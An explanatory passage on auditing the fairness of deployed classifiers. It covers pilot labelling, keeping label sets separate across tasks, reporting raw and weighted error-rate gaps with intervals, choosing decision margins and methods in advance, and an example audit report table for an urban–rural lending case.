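Small samples can miss real changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that decline to answer when unsure, and found that 2,000 monitoring checks had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a mild change in outcomes. New labels restored precision to 0.913 after a somewhat larger change, but only by roughly halving the share of cases the system answered.

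A pilot sample can still support a sensitivity analysis. With labels for 50 random members of group b, an auditor could estimate the qualified share to within about 14 percentage points. A result near 50% would be strong evidence against the earlier scenario in which only 25% were qualified, but not against the uneven scenario in which 45% were. If no rural members have labels, the auditor should label them first, because they account for almost all the width of the bounds.

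The auditor should also avoid using the same labels for more than one task. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) divides its labelled target patients into three separate sets, one to correct for prevalence, one to set decision thresholds and one to evaluate the results. It warns that reusing labels across these tasks can make an audit too optimistic. Splitting leaves fewer cases for each task, so an auditor with only a few dozen positives may do better to use them all to estimate the error rates directly.

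### What the report should state

Readers cannot interpret a gap without knowing which population it describes. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used census data on employment to compare a regularly updated model with its original version, measuring how updating changed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the average gap by 0.69 points. When they applied the census's person weights to the same predictions, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. These figures are descriptive and have no intervals, but they show why a report should print the raw and weighted gaps side by side.

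The report should also give each group's rates. In the same example, the FPR for Black people rose under both weightings, by 0.56 and 1.06 points. The unweighted gap narrowed even though the model had become worse for them.

Ceross and Zhu recommend that a report document the target population, the audit data, the uncertainty, the decision rule and the results for each group. The data description should include how the auditor sampled cases and obtained labels, with a separate count for each combination of group and outcome. They also recommend fixing a decision margin before seeing the results. For example, an auditor might treat gaps below 5 points as acceptable and reach a verdict only if the whole uncertainty interval for the gap falls on one side of that margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and they warn against presenting it as evidence that no problem exists.

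The auditor should also choose the interval method in advance. In one simulated setting with 2,000 audits, Ceross and Zhu built two kinds of bootstrap interval from the same data and random draws, with identical widths but different positions. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. An auditor who tried both and kept the more decisive result would make more mistakes. The same risk applies to weighting variables, estimation methods and caps, so the report should state when the auditor chose them and include any later alternatives as additional results.

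An auditor can still make a recommendation when the result is inconclusive. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) use four recommendations: fix the model, monitor it, collect more data, or do nothing for now. They choose among these based on the size of the gap, the width of its interval and the number of positives in the smaller group. In 38 audits of benchmark datasets, using the size of the gap alone led to 32 recommendations to fix the model. Using all three factors led to 8, and changed 20 of the other recommendations to collecting more data.

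In simulations where serious bias was very rare, the fuller rule's extra caution delayed intervention too long. Fan and Wang suggest targeted sampling or precautionary policies for rare but serious harms. Their rule also relies mainly on sampling error to measure the strength of evidence, so a large test set from the wrong population could pass easily. The auditor therefore still needs to report the sensitivity analysis.

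A compact report for the urban–rural audit could look like this, assuming a 5-point margin and equal numbers of qualified and unqualified test cases in each group.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All applicants in the lender's new service area, with the dates covered |
| Weighting variables | Location, within each group |
| Weighting method | Ratio of target share to test-set share, no cap, chosen before calculating any gap |
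| Effective sample size, qualified | Group a: 1,000 of 1,000; group b: 39 of 100 |
| Effective sample size, unqualified | Group a: 1,000 of 1,000; group b: 39 of 100 |
| TPR, raw and weighted | Group a: 0.84 and 0.84; group b: 0.84 and 0.69 |
| Raw gap | 0 (95% interval −0.075 to 0.075) |
| Weighted gap | 0.15 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.306) |
| Sensitivity to unstable labels | Gap closes if group b's odds of being qualified fall to a fifth, or if the two groups' odds move in opposite directions by a factor of 2.1 |
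| Verdict | Inconclusive; obtain labels for rural members of group b |
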